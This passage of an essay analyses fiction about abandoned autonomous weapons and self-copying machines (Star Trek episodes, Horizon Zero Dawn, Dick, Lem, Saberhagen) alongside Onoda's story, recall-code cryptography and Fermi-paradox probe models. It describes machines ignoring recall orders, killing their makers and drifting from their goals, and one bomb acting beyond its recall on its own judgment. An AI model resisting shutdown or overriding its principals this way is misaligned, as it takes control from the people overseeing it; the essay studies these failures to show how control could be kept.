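The bomb should also weigh how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that destroying a base in peacetime is 50 times as bad as wasting a bomb in wartime. A bomb that weighed this would turn back even without a code, because a 1 in 21 chance of the far worse mistake outweighs a 20 in 21 chance of the smaller one. But the enemy would soon notice that plain forgeries worked, and would send them to all 990 bombs that the Druoda hadn't recalled. The odds against a genuine order would rise to 99 to 1 and the bomb should then fly on again, so making the bomb more cautious wouldn't replace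 a code for long.

Real cryptography has better methods than a password. If the Druoda stored the same secret in every bomb, an enemy who captured a dud, as the Maquis captured Dreadnought, could extract the secret and recall all the others. With a digital signature, a method from the 1970s, the makers sign each order with a private key kept at home. The bomb carries only a public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. Each order also needs to name the bomb and mission it applies to, or an enemy could record a genuine recall and replay it to other bombs.

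### Thirty-two bombs that have stopped listening

One of the 33 other bombs made the crater on the planet, and the remaining 32 catch up with Voyager. The bomb on board tells them that the recall is valid, but they ignore it because they have come within two light years of the target, after which nobody can cancel the mission. Voyager was only 2.3 light years from Salina Prime when the bomb took over, so the others might have accepted the recall if the argument on board had been shorter.

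The Druoda presumably added the cut-off to block forged orders, which an enemy is most likely to send when the bombs are nearly overhead. But it also blocks genuine orders with the right code, just when the Druoda have the least time to try anything else.

The bomb decides to destroy the others. It tells Kim that its mission is still to protect its people and that only the target has changed. It then lets the others collect it, travels with them to a safe distance from Voyager and explodes, destroying all 32.

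The Druoda ordered their bombs to destroy an installation, presumably to protect themselves. During the war, following the order served that purpose. Three years into a peace, destroying the installation would kill people for nothing and might well restart the war. The 32 other bombs are still following the order, but the one on Voyager acts on the purpose behind it, as armies hope a soldier will when he is out of contact and his orders no longer fit the situation.

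Not every bomb should have this freedom, though. The recall only orders this one to stop, and it decides on its own to attack the others. Earlier in the episode, it shouts at Kim that it has a duty to protect its people, which at that point it intends to do by bombing Salina Prime. Its purpose is the same both times, but it chooses well the second time because it has learned from an order with a valid code that the war is over.

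The Druoda protected the other 32 bombs against false orders but not against another Druoda bomb. The 32 reject the bomb's message, but after asking Voyager to send the bomb over, they tow it with a tractor beam, apparently without asking what it now intends to do.

Brannon Braga, one of the episode's writers, got the idea from a television documentary about Russia's nuclear warheads after the Cold War. Memory Alpha quotes him as worrying that someone could launch them by accident or sell them on the black market. The episode includes both dangers. A trader offers to take the bomb from Janeway if he can keep its most dangerous component. When she refuses, he tries to steal it, and the bomb destroys his ship.

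### The lieutenant who waited for his major

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, rejected true messages for far longer than the bomb did. He landed on the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 with orders to fight as a guerrilla and never to surrender or take his own life. His superiors promised the army would come back for him. American forces took the island within months, and Onoda went into the hills with three other soldiers.

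In October 1945, Onoda and his companions found a leaflet saying the war was over and decided it was a trick. They thought the same of a printed surrender order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had commanded the Japanese forces in the Philippines, and later of letters and photographs from their families. One of the men slipped away in 1949 and gave himself up. A search party shot another in 1954, and the police shot Onoda's last companion in 1972. By common estimates, the group killed about 30 islanders.

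In February 1974 a young Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda and told him that the war had ended. Onoda said he would stop fighting only if a superior officer ordered him to. Suzuki took home photographs as proof of their meeting, and the government traced Onoda's former commander, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller. Taniguchi flew to Lubang in March and read out an order relieving Onoda of his duties. Onoda obeyed, 29 years after he had gone into the hills.

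Onoda stayed loyal to his chain of command and, like the tank in "The Last Command" that halts for its old commander, stopped once the right man reached him. The earlier search parties had tried to prove to him that the war was over. Suzuki found out what proof Onoda would accept and arranged for him to get it, much as Kim stops arguing about compassion and tells the bomb to look for its code.

The many messages Onoda received should have convinced him sooner only if they came from separate sources. Suppose a leaflet is four times as likely to appear if the war is over as if it isn't. Five leaflets from five unconnected people would multiply the odds that the war is over by four five times, or by 1,024. If a single propaganda office might have produced all five, together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than the first alone, because an office that had printed one false leaflet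 would probably print more.

Onoda dismissed everything as an enemy trick, even newspapers and his brother's voice over a loudspeaker. That explanation was reasonable for the first leaflet. It grew less likely with time, because the enemy would have had to keep up an elaborate deception for decades to catch a few men on a small island. Onoda seems to have judged each message separately, and any one of them could have been fake.

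An order to Onoda was hard to forge, because the enemy couldn't easily produce a convincing impersonator of Major Taniguchi. If Taniguchi had died, the Japanese government could probably have found another officer whom Onoda would accept.

### A swarm with no way in

Onoda would still obey an order from the right person, but in the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), a manufacturer of war robots leaves nobody able to give one. The player controls Aloy, a hunter in the thirty-first century who pieces the story together from old recordings.

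Ted Faro's company sells Chariots, war robots that operate in swarms, build more of themselves, and can turn living matter into fuel when their supplies run out. According to Horizon Wiki, Faro has their software encrypted and insists that his programmers leave out any back door, a hidden way in that the company could use itself. The Chariots can also instantly take control of an enemy's automated weapons, which helps explain his decision, since no customer would want a Chariot that somebody else could hijack.

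In *Horizon Zero Dawn and Horizon Forbidden West*, Bosman and van Wieringen (2023) connect Faro's name with the biblical Pharaoh. They note that chariots gave Egypt's army its advantage over the Israelites but then sank in the seabed mud, trapping the army when the water came back. Similarly, the security that makes Faro's robots worth buying also keeps him out when he needs to stop them.

In late 2064, a fault causes a swarm owned by a corporation, the Hartz-Timor Energy Combine, to stop obeying its chain of command. According to Horizon Wiki, the swarm ignores stand-down codes, attacks its owner's staff and multiplies faster than it should. Faro tells his programmers to send it a software update, and they remind him that he has made this impossible. He asks for help from Elisabet Sobeck, a roboticist who had resigned when he started making weapons. A day later, she tells him that the swarm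 will consume all life on Earth within 15 months.

The swarm is a borderline case of an abandoned weapon, since Sobeck concludes that it now serves only itself, which sounds more like a rebellion. But its makers designed it to fight whatever opposed it, replace its losses and feed on living things when nobody supplied it. It still does all of this skilfully after the fault has cut it off, but it no longer recognises a side to fight for.

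The robots would still obey a valid shutdown command. Horizon Wiki quotes General Aaron Herres, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying, "If we had their deactivation codes, we could shut them all down." But he estimates that cracking a set of codes would take half a century, and the world has 16 months at best. Sobeck's figure is 15 months, one-fortieth of the time needed to crack the codes.

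With ordinary encryption, 40 computers could split the search for a key and finish fifty years' work in 15 months. The story therefore works only if the game's fictional quantum encryption prevents splitting the search, or if the swarm uses too many sets of codes to break in time. The second explanation has some support, because fifty years is the time needed to break one set, and Sobeck's eventual plan involves breaking them all.

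The encryption would have done no harm if somebody trustworthy had kept a copy of the codes. One person might lose them or have them stolen, but the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to divide a secret among several people so that, for example, any three of five can recover it and any two learn nothing. Suppose each person independently has an 80 percent chance of being available in an emergency and a 5 percent chance of letting the enemy steal their share. At least three people would be available 94 percent of the time, and the enemy would get three shares only about once in 860 times. A single keeper with the same chances would be available 80 percent of the time and would lose the codes to the enemy one time in 20, so dividing the codes makes the robots both easier to stop and harder to hijack.

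Faro's company has nothing like this, so Sobeck plans for what will happen after everyone is dead. Her team builds GAIA, an artificial intelligence that will break the codes, shut down the swarm and then bring life back to the planet from stored embryos and other materials. To give her team time to finish, the generals tell the public that she is building a superweapon, and people all over the world die fighting to delay the robots.

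MINERVA, the part of GAIA responsible for the codes, deactivates the swarm after about 50 years, according to Horizon Wiki. It broadcasts the command from huge transmission towers that other machines have built, but too late to save any of the swarm's victims.

Nearly a thousand years later, the codes prove as dangerous as Faro feared. HADES, the part of GAIA meant to wipe the planet clean if the restoration went wrong, has become independent and sets out to destroy the new life too. According to PlayStation's *Horizon Zero Dawn*, it tries to reawaken the swarm by broadcasting from one of the same towers. With the codes broken, a signal can start the robots as well as stop them, and many still lie buried in working order because MINERVA only switched them off. A safer shutdown command would have destroyed an essential part, such as the processors, so that no later signal could revive them.

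Aloy stops HADES with the Master Override, a shutdown device that Sobeck had built for GAIA. Faro had first suggested it, but Sobeck refused because she wouldn't take safety advice from the man who had caused the disaster. She changed her mind when GAIA told her he was right. After Sobeck's death, Faro deleted the archive of human knowledge that she had meant for the new generations, and killed the remaining scientists on her team so that they couldn't rebuild it.

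## Weapons that copy themselves: does the original goal survive?

The war robots in *Horizon Zero Dawn* build more of themselves, and a single broadcast could still reactivate them after nearly a thousand years underground. Saberhagen's berserkers have built their own successors for fifty thousand years and still follow their original order. Both stories assume that a machine that can build working copies of itself from raw materials passes on its goal intact. Stories by Philip K. Dick and the Polish writer Stanisław Lem give reasons to doubt this.

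### Factories that redesign their own weapons

In Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), the Soviet Union has almost won a nuclear war, and the governments on the American side have fled to the Moon. The American side then brings in the claws, small robots with spinning blades that hide in the ash and go for the throat of anyone who comes near. Automatic factories deep underground make them. Nobody wants to go near the factories, so the makers leave them to run by themselves. In less than a year, the claws turn the war around.

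The claws find living things by their warmth and kill them. Their order makes no exception for the makers' own troops, who rely on a wrist tab whose radiation disables any nearby claw. If a soldier loses his tab, the claws will attack him too.

Then the factories start producing their own designs. One new model looks like a wounded soldier on a crutch, and another like a small boy with a teddy bear. Soldiers take them into their bunkers out of pity, and the first one inside lets in the rest. The new models are lined with lead, so the tabs don't affect them, and they kill soldiers on both sides.

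An American major, Hendricks, crosses the lines to negotiate and finds only three people left at the Soviet post. One of them, Rudi, tells him that the machines are still "carrying out the original idea". He has a good case, because the tab was separate from the order and kept the claws from carrying it out. Keeping the tab working did not help a factory build claws that could reach more people.

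The machines' type plates show the survivors that there must be a Second Variety they haven't identified. Klaus, another of the three, shoots Rudi as the suspected Second Variety, but Rudi turns out to be human. Later the third survivor, a young woman called Tasso, shoots Klaus, and he bursts into gears and wheels. Hendricks, who is badly hurt, lets her take his one-seat escape ship and tells her the signal that will guide her to the secret base on the Moon. Then he reads on Klaus's plate that Klaus was a Fourth Variety. More machines come over the hill, including a line of identical Tassos. Each carries a bomb like the one Tasso used against the other models, and Hendricks's last thought is that the machines are already designing weapons to use against each other.

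He may be right, but that wouldn't prove that their goal has changed. By destroying Klaus and a crowd of the boys, Tasso got a ride to the place where the remaining makers thought they were safe. A machine whose only goal was to kill humans would do the same. It also isn't clear that the models are at war, since a boy, a wounded soldier and two Tassos walk towards Hendricks side by side. Tasso does say that each variety comes from a different factory and that they don't seem to work together. If the factories compete for metal or victims, each has a reason to destroy the others' machines. The order doesn't forbid this, because it protects nobody.

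### Machines with no mission left

In Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), the crew of a heavily armed spaceship, the *Invincible*, land on the desert planet Regis III to find out what happened to its sister ship, the *Condor*. The *Condor*'s crew are dead. Swarms of tiny metal "flies" wiped their memories so completely that they could no longer look after themselves.

*Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, the critic N. Katherine Hayles's foreword to the 2020 edition, explains a hypothesis from Lauda, one of the scientists, about where the flies came from. Millions of years ago, a ship from another star landed on Regis III. The visitors died, but their machines survived and went on building new machines with small changes. The machines fought the planet's native life and one another, and the flies are among the winners.

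Hayles points out that the machines ran on sunlight, which favoured small ones because they need less energy. Small machines also get more sunlight for their weight, because a solar-powered machine collects energy through its surface but has to power its whole bulk. A machine a tenth as long in every direction has a hundredth of the surface and a thousandth of the bulk, so each gram gets ten times as much sunlight. A single fly is almost harmless and can do very little, but a large swarm can produce electromagnetic fields strong enough to erase a person's memory.

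Nothing in this history required the machines to keep doing the job they were built for. Suppose the first machines guarded the landed ship, but a copying mistake made one in a million stop guarding and use the energy it saved to build 1 percent more copies than the guards did in each generation. After about 1,400 generations, half the machines would no longer be guards. After 2,800, only one in a million would still be a guard. If a generation lasted ten years, this would take 28,000 years, far less than the millions of years Lauda's machines have had.

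Lem's story works even if the first machines weren't weapons. By the time the humans arrive, the flies have no mission, so they don't meet the definition of an abandoned weapon, even if their ancestors did. They behave as they do because machines that behaved differently left fewer copies of themselves.

This also explains why the crew's firepower fails. The swarm has no headquarters to bomb and doesn't depend on any single fly. If the crew burned 99 percent of the flies and the survivors doubled their numbers every month, the swarm would be back to full strength within seven months. The crew's most powerful machine, an unmanned vehicle with an antimatter gun, makes matters worse, because the swarm scrambles its electronic brain and the crew has to destroy the vehicle. To win, the crew would have to devastate the whole planet.

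Rohan, the ship's navigator, does better by not fighting. He walks into the flies' territory to look for missing men, staying calm and wearing a device that masks his brain activity, and comes back unharmed. The flies react to threats but don't seek out victims. A berserker would have killed him, because its order to destroy life applies even to people who pose no threat. Rohan decides that "not everything everywhere is for us", and wants humans to leave the planet alone.

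### How copying wears an order away

In Lauda's story, copying errors create machines that behave differently, and selection then makes some of them common. Even without selection, errors can gradually erase the original order if nothing corrects them.

Suppose that each time a machine builds a successor, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the order changes. The chance that the order is still unchanged is about 90 percent after 100 generations, 37 percent after 1,000, and less than 1 percent after 5,000. Machines that built a new generation every fifty years would reach the thousandth in fifty thousand years, which is the age of Saberhagen's berserkers.

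Those figures apply to a single line of descent. Out of 1,000 separate lines, about 370 would still have the original order after 1,000 generations, and the other 630 would have altered versions that didn't match one another. Few of these would be workable new goals, because most errors in a complicated instruction do nothing or break something, just as a misprint in a recipe rarely produces a different dish. Copying errors also differ from the goal drift that researchers have measured in AI agents, in which one system departs from its goal while it works.

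Error correction makes the order much more likely to survive. Suppose each machine carries three copies of the order and, before building a successor, compares them and follows the majority. The order is lost only if at least two copies go wrong in the same generation. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is about 3 in a million, so the order has a 99.7 percent chance of lasting 1,000 generations. With five copies, at least three would have to go wrong in the same generation. The chance of that is about 1 in 100 million, so the order would probably last a million generations. The true odds are better still, because the bad copies would also need to contain the same error to form a majority.

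The errors might not be independent, though. A burst of radiation or a fault in the vote-counting machinery could spoil every copy at once. Voting also protects only the wording of the order. The sensors that detect life could gradually change, and the machines would then attack different things even if "Destroy all life" were copied perfectly. And error correction wouldn't have stopped the factories in "Second Variety", which changed their designs on purpose. Their makers would have had to forbid them to redesign certain parts.

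Living things had a harder problem, because they had to acquire error correction while already copying themselves. According to *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025), if early self-copying molecules made too many errors, they could reliably copy only about 100 units, far too few to encode any known error-correcting enzyme. Life seems to have needed error correction before it could store the instructions for it. Researchers had proposed several ways around this but had tested them only in models. Engineers can avoid the problem by installing error correction before the first launch, but their machines must then copy the error correction too, and any line that lost it would start to change much faster.

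### Could killer machines explain the silence?

Self-copying machines also come up in real science, in the Fermi paradox, the question of why we see no sign of other civilisations. They make this harder to explain, because a single civilisation could fill the galaxy with self-copying probes. A probe could fly to a nearby star, build several copies of itself from an asteroid and send them on. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, cites estimates that such probes could explore every star in the galaxy in as little as ten million years, a small fraction of the Earth's age.

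Under the berserker hypothesis, somebody built self-copying machines to kill, and the machines have destroyed any civilisation that made itself noticeable. David Brin, an astrophysicist and science fiction writer, discussed the idea in "The Great Silence", his 1983 survey of proposed explanations for why we have found no sign of alien civilisations.

The berserker hypothesis has one clear advantage over many other explanations, which is that it needs only one civilisation to build the machines. Those other explanations need every civilisation to make the same choice, such as staying at home, and *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) repeats the standard objection that such uniform behaviour is very unlikely. But the berserker machines must themselves behave uniformly across the galaxy for as long as new civilisations keep appearing, so the hypothesis depends on their original orders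 surviving.

The hypothesis also has to explain why we are here. Oxygen has been building up in the Earth's atmosphere for more than two billion years, and a good telescope around another star could detect it as a likely sign of life. Machines ordered to destroy all life, like Saberhagen's, would have had plenty of time to come and sterilise the planet. The hypothesis fits the facts better if the machines target only technology, because our survival so far is then weak evidence against it. A machine 20 light years away would have received a 1940 radio broadcast in 1960 and, travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light, would get here in about 3960.

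In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) uses game theory to explain why a civilisation might build such weapons. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. If they meet repeatedly, peace can be the better choice, because each can punish the other for an attack. Two civilisations that know nothing of each other and meet only once cannot deter each other this way, so Ellery concludes that the game forces them into a "Berserker strategy".

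That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. Attacking is the better choice only if the attack is likely to work and can't be traced, and if the weapons won't later turn on their senders. A failed attack could turn a harmless neighbour into an enemy. Ellery draws the milder practical lesson that a civilisation that fears its neighbours should explore thoroughly to find out who they are, and that self-copying probes are the best way to do it.

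### Could the order last across a galaxy?

The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. If the machines advance in steps of 5 light years, they need 20,000 generations to cross it. At one error per thousand copies, the chance that a given line of descent arrives with its order unchanged is about 2 in a billion. If each machine carries three copies of the order and corrects errors by majority vote, the chance rises to 94 percent.

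But the worst line matters more than the typical one. Suppose there are 1,000 machines at each of 100 billion stars. Even if each carried five copies of its order, about a million would get an altered order in every generation. Nearly all of the altered machines would fail, but if just one built copies of itself faster than the rest, selection could spread its version, as it did on Regis III. With fifteen copies of the order in each machine, the chance of even one alteration in all 20,000 generations would be only about 1 in 80.

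So makers who were careful enough could probably protect an order from random errors, even on this scale. They would have much more trouble with a fault that affected every copy at once, or with machines clever enough to improve their own designs.

### Probes that wear out

A self-copying machine can also keep its original order but lose the ability to carry it out. Kowald's *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) describes how a machine with slightly inaccurate tools builds a slightly worse machine, which builds a worse one still, even though the software stays the same. The title refers to the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that self-copying machines are possible in principle, and to a large asteroid where such a probe might find what it needed.

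Kowald illustrates this with what he calls a toy model. Each new probe works 5 percent less well than the one that built it, so after n generations its quality is 0.95 to the power n. The time it needs to build a copy is 425 years divided by the amount by which its quality exceeds 0.1. A first-generation probe therefore needs 500 years, but a fortieth-generation probe needs about 15,000. After 45 generations, quality falls below 0.1 and copying stops.

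The stars in the model are 5 light years apart, and the probes fly at 1 percent of the speed of light. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and never get beyond 225 light years. Many civilisations could each have a small sphere of probes around them, with no probes near us.

The breakdown isn't inevitable, because errors stop building up above a certain level of accuracy. Living cells normally work above that level. Kowald accepts that engineers could build probes that do the same, but he thinks nobody would pay for them. High accuracy takes extra time and equipment, and builders who live a few thousand years at most would gain little from probes that reach distant stars long after they are dead.

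This explanation has to hold for every civilisation, a weakness the berserker hypothesis avoids. A single civilisation that insisted on accurate probes could fill the galaxy, and the builders of a weapon might well insist on them. Kowald argues that distant stars are less of a military threat, but a government determined never to have a rival would care about range. In his model, its probes could reach the far side of the galaxy if it cut the loss per copy from one part in 20 to about one part in 8,700.

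Ellery replies that error-correcting codes can protect a probe's plans, and that precise measurement and calibration can maintain its manufacturing quality. Only calibration answers Kowald directly, because his probes fail even when their plans are perfect. That answer is reasonable, because a probe could check its tools against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom. Every atom of that kind is the same, so this standard would never wear out.

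If Kowald is right, a fleet of berserkers would stop a few hundred light years from home. The order to kill would still be intact in the last machines, but no machine would be able to carry it out.

### Probes that hunt other probes

Several researchers have asked whether copying errors could also reduce the number of probes by turning some into predators. A probe needs refined metal to copy itself, and the easiest source may be another probe.

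*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) objects that the predators would start too late. The original probes spread outwards from their home star at full speed. A predator that appears behind the front has to stop and copy itself as often as they do, so it never catches up. If it appears to the east of the home star, the probes heading west will reach the far edge of the galaxy first.

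Forgan tested the idea in a computer simulation of 500 stars linked into a network. He used the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists apply to predators and prey such as foxes and rabbits. In the simplest version, the number of prey, R, changes at the rate aR − bRP, because prey reproduce on their own and die when they meet predators. The number of predators, P, changes at the rate cRP − mP, because predators multiply by eating prey and otherwise die off. Forgan also limited how many prey each star could support, and let both kinds of probe travel between stars.

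The predators can't finish off the prey because they starve when prey become scarce. Predator numbers hold steady when cR equals m. In Forgan's main example, c and m are both 1 and the unit is a thousand probes, so a star with no probes arriving or leaving would settle at about 1,000 prey, a twentieth of the 20,000 it could support. In other runs the numbers kept rising and falling. Large numbers of prey survived throughout, so Forgan concluded that predators don't explain why we see no probes. Even so, a thousand small machines could easily go unnoticed in a planetary system.

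Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, question whether the predators would starve. Unlike a fox, which can't live on grass, a probe that begins to eat other probes still has its mining equipment. They therefore let the predators also grow on raw materials, at a rate A, which makes the predator population change at the rate cRP + (A − m)P. They also let a few of the original probes continually turn into predators.

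This changes the outcome. In the example, A is 0.95 and m is only 0.2, so the predators multiply even without prey. The prey grow at a rate of 1, but lose 0.01 to mutation and 0.5 for each unit of predators. Once there are two units of predators, the prey, which are the original probes, decline until they die out. The mutants spread in their place almost as fast as the originals would have. The galaxy still fills with probes, so this version explains the silence even less well than Forgan's.

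Chen and colleagues also advise designers, surprisingly, against making a probe stop gathering materials if it no longer recognises the others as its own kind. Linking the two functions could produce a mutant that eats only the originals, which would hold down the total number of probes. Chen and colleagues want the probes to spread, but someone more worried about runaway weapons might prefer to link the functions for that reason.

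None of these models tests the berserker hypothesis, because berserkers hunt life and the equations include no living worlds or civilisations. The predators in the models hunt probes for metal. Showing that such predators can't explain the silence doesn't rule out berserkers as the explanation.

In Chen and colleagues' model, a probe becomes a predator when it stops recognising the others as its own kind. If a fleet of berserkers developed only that fault, the mutants would still have the order to destroy life, and they would also consume other berserkers. If the mutants lost their original mission as well, as the 2011 paper supposes, the killing would end wherever they took over. That might be too late for most planets, because the original machines at the front would stay ahead of the predators and need to reach a living world only once. A civilisation that arose there afterwards would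 meet machines that sought its metal but had no order to kill it.

Somebody might also build hunters deliberately. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* cites Carl Sagan and William Newman's 1983 suggestion that some civilisations made machines to prey on self-copying probes. To keep up with their targets, the hunters would probably have to copy themselves too. An order to destroy all self-copying machines would then include the hunters, much as an order to destroy all life included the Builders.

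### Keeping control of the copies

Sagan and Newman thought wise civilisations would avoid building self-copying probes, because unchecked copying could consume the galaxy. Forgan doubts a ban would hold, since a small group within a single civilisation might be able to break it.

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that a strategic AI would see uncontrolled copying as a major risk and would therefore expand slowly. Each probe would build only two or three others, and the launching civilisation would keep the power to shut any of them down. Even at that pace, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. Ivliev presents this scenario as a hypothesis and doesn't model how copying errors would affect it.

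They would also be harder to shut down the farther away they were. A recall order would take 50,000 years to reach a probe 50,000 light years away. Even at 100 light years, a civilisation would learn of a fault by radio a century late, and its reply would take another century to arrive.

A limit built into each machine avoids this delay. Ellery suggests one modelled on the Hayflick limit, the number of times an ordinary human cell can divide before it stops. Each probe would carry a count of its generation, and the last generation would build nothing. With steps of 5 light years, a limit of 100 generations would keep the probes within 500 light years of home, and nobody would have to send a signal. But the machines would also have to copy the count correctly. A line that lost it would go on multiplying after the others had stopped, as cancer cells do when they escape the Hayflick limit.

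## What the stories have in common and where they differ

Most of the makers in these stories worry about an enemy taking control of the weapon, but hardly any plan for having to regain control themselves. In a scene from "Dreadnought" that Reactor quotes, one character explains that the Cardassians made their missile adaptable, evasive and armed, "in other words, unstoppable". Another asks how the rebels stopped it and is told that they didn't. The Ikarrans' purity test, the Druoda bombs' cut-off and Faro's encryption were meant to keep enemies out but also shut out the makers.

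Twelve of the stories compare as follows, with more guesswork in the intent column than in the order column.

| Story | Order | Intent | How contact failed | What could stop it | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Gun" (1952) | Shoot whatever flies | Keep attackers away from the city | The makers died | People on foot with crowbars, for a while | Repair carts are on the way |
| "Second Variety" (1953) | Kill living things | Win a war | The makers left the factories to run alone | Wrist tabs, until new models ignored them | A machine leaves for the makers' Moon base |
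| "I Made You" (1954) | Guard part of the Moon | Keep enemies out | Damage broke the friend-or-foe identifier | Cutting off its power, in theory | It kills its programmer |
| Berserker series (from 1963) | Destroy all life | Destroy the Red Race | Nearly all the makers died | Force, one machine at a time | Others remain |
| "The Night of the Trolls" (1963), the sentry | Keep out anyone without a pass | Protect a starship and its crew | The staff died or lay in suspended animation | A crew member with his pass | Jackson takes the controls |
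| *The Invincible* (1964) | Unknown | Unknown | The makers died | Devastating the planet | Rohan wants humans to leave it alone |
| "The Last Command" (1967) | Fight the enemy | Win a war that is now over | It lay buried for seventy years | Its old commander | It halts for him |
| "Infection" (1994) | Kill anyone who isn't a pure Ikarran | Protect Ikarra from invaders | No Ikarran counted as pure | Proof that Ikarra is dead | It gives up and tears itself from its host |
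| "Prototype" (1996) | Destroy the enemy | Win, and stop when the makers chose | The robots killed the makers | Wear and losses | The war goes on |
| "Dreadnought" (1996) | Destroy a fuel depot | Hurt the Cardassians | An alien moved it across the galaxy | Sabotage from inside | Torres makes it explode |
| "Warhead" (1999) | Destroy a military base | Protect the Druoda in wartime | A crash damaged its memory | A recall order with a valid code | One bomb destroys itself and 32 others |
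| *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017) | Fight for the swarm's owner | Win wars for customers | A fault, with no back door | The deactivation codes | The codes work, decades too late |

### Six gaps between order and intent

The stories can be sorted by what the makers would have had to change to prevent the harm. Dick's gun, the berserkers and the claws in "Second Variety" needed narrower orders.

The Ikarrans did narrow their order, but they wrote a bad definition of whom to protect.

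The Bolo on New Devon and the missile in "Dreadnought" both have outdated information. The Bolo is wrong about the year, and the missile is wrong about where it is. Better instruments might have kept both planets out of danger without any change to the weapons' orders.

The bomb in "Warhead" has received a recall order but doesn't believe it is genuine, so it needs a way to check.

The robots in "Prototype" know who their makers are, but they have a goal that excludes peace, so they kill them when they understand that a truce is coming. News that the war was over could have saved New Devon a great deal of trouble, but the same news led the robots to kill the Pralor. Before telling an abandoned weapon that its war is over, anyone who meets one would therefore want to know whether it is only unaware of the fact or has a goal that excludes peace.

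In *The Invincible*, over many generations of copying, the machines lost whatever goal the first ones had. Wording the goal better wouldn't have helped, because none of the wording survived.

Several weapons belong under two of these headings. The Ikarrans' bad definition of whom to protect also meant that nobody could give a recall order. In "Dreadnought", the missile is wrong about its location and distrusts Torres, and each problem keeps the other from being solved. Either working navigation or trust in her would have been enough. In "Second Variety", the order was too broad from the start, and the factories may since have changed it.

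The trouble in "Prototype" lies mainly in the robots' goal, though the story could also count as a case of bad definition, since the robots came to see their makers as enemies. A rule that no robot may harm a Pralor would have fixed the definition and saved the Pralor, but their robots would still have gone on killing the Cravic after both peoples had agreed to stop fighting.

Other stories are harder to classify. Grumbler attacks its programmer because a part broke, and its order may have been sound. The swarm in *Horizon Zero Dawn* also has a fault. Laumer's sentry mostly does what its makers wanted.

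The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists some stranger variations on the berserkers. In Piers Anthony's *Macroscope* (1969), machines send out transmissions that erase any mind capable of understanding them, and their purpose may in a sense be benevolent. The Architects in Adrian Tchaikovsky's *Shards of Earth* (2021) reshape planets without caring about the effect on anyone. In both books it is hard to find a gap between what was ordered and what was intended, because the intent in the first may be good and hidden, and the destroyers in the second have no interest in their victims.

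### What the endings imply about repair

Characters in most of these stories use force, but it rarely ends the threat. The crew in Dick's story wreck a gun that will soon be working again, and humans who destroy one berserker have to face the next. Force succeeds in "Dreadnought" because there is only one missile.

A weapon's destruction also doesn't prove that it was beyond correction. Dreadnought had just decided that Torres was loyal when she blew it up. A few more minutes of talk might have been enough, but she had good reason not to wait, since it had appeared to give in once before.

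An argument can change a weapon's beliefs more easily than its goals, so a writer who ends a story with a successful argument is treating the fault as a false belief, whatever cause the plot gave earlier. This makes sense in "Warhead", where the bomb is misinformed, but less so in "Infection". There, the doctor has just explained that the fault is in the definition of purity when the commander fixes it by telling the weapon a fact about the state of the planet, and Reactor's reviewer jokes that the weapon disappears "in a puff of illogic".

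Some of these weapons stop for a person or command whose authority they recognise. The Bolo on New Devon halts for its old commander, and the sentry at the space centre lets Jackson take the controls once it has read his pass. The right person could easily have stopped either machine decades earlier. The swarm in *Horizon Zero Dawn* also shuts down when it receives a valid command, but by then it has killed everyone who wanted it stopped.

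The bomb that sacrifices itself in "Warhead" is the most hopeful case, since it goes beyond obeying a recall order and acts on what its makers wanted. But 32 other bombs, apparently of the same design, don't change course. Its makers could hardly have planned for the one that does to crash, lose its memory, make a friend and hear the argument before it crossed the two-light-year limit.

In the stories with no real ending, the chance of repair usually came early and has passed. "Prototype" offers another chance with a new robot. It has no goal yet, so it has no reason to resist being given a good one. But 3947 is standing beside it, and one peaceful robot wouldn't have stopped two armies.

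In *The Invincible*, however, nobody can restore the flies to their original purpose, because nobody knows what it was and the flies no longer have any part that serves it.

### Makers who wanted a massacre

Some readers will object that calling these weapons misaligned understates their makers' responsibility. The berserkers' makers wanted a machine that destroys life, and that is what they built. On this view, their fault was wanting to exterminate, and describing the problem as a gap between what they ordered and what they intended treats a crime as a wording mistake.

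Several of the writers lean towards this view themselves. J. Michael Straczynski, posting as Jms at B5 in the online thread *ATTN JMS*, wrote that the Ikarrans built their weapons after hearing of a great enemy rampaging through the galaxy. He agreed with Sinclair's judgment of them: "When you become obsessed with the enemy, you *become* the enemy." In Dick's story, Dorle imagines that the dead race accepted guns and uniforms as a natural part of life, "an institution, like the church and the state", and honoured the men who made a career of them. *Planet Stories* printed the story in 1952, while the United States was fighting in Korea and testing nuclear weapons, and Dick's readers would have recognised the society he described.

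The Cold War comparison also implies that both sides share the guilt. The m0vie blog sees mutually assured destruction behind "Prototype". Under that doctrine, each of two powers keeps the peace by threatening to destroy the other if attacked. The threat is more convincing if nobody can call it off, so each side has a reason to leave out a recall order, and neither can safely add one alone. In that episode, the Pralor and the Cravic built nearly identical robots and met the same end. Saberhagen's publisher similarly describes the berserkers as the only legacy of "a war of mutual extinction".

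The blog compares the robots to Bele and Lokai, the last two men of a dead planet in a 1969 *Star Trek* episode, who keep fighting each other. They are people, and nobody programmed them. Their hatred outlasts their world without any help from machines, which suggests that the machines may not be the main problem.

The objection fits only some of the stories. The Druoda launched their bombs by accident and tried to call them back, so their only fault was carelessness with weapons, which also causes the trouble on New Devon. The staff who left a tank to guard their sleeping colleagues did nothing wicked. None of these makers wanted to exterminate anyone, so such a wish can't explain what their weapons do.

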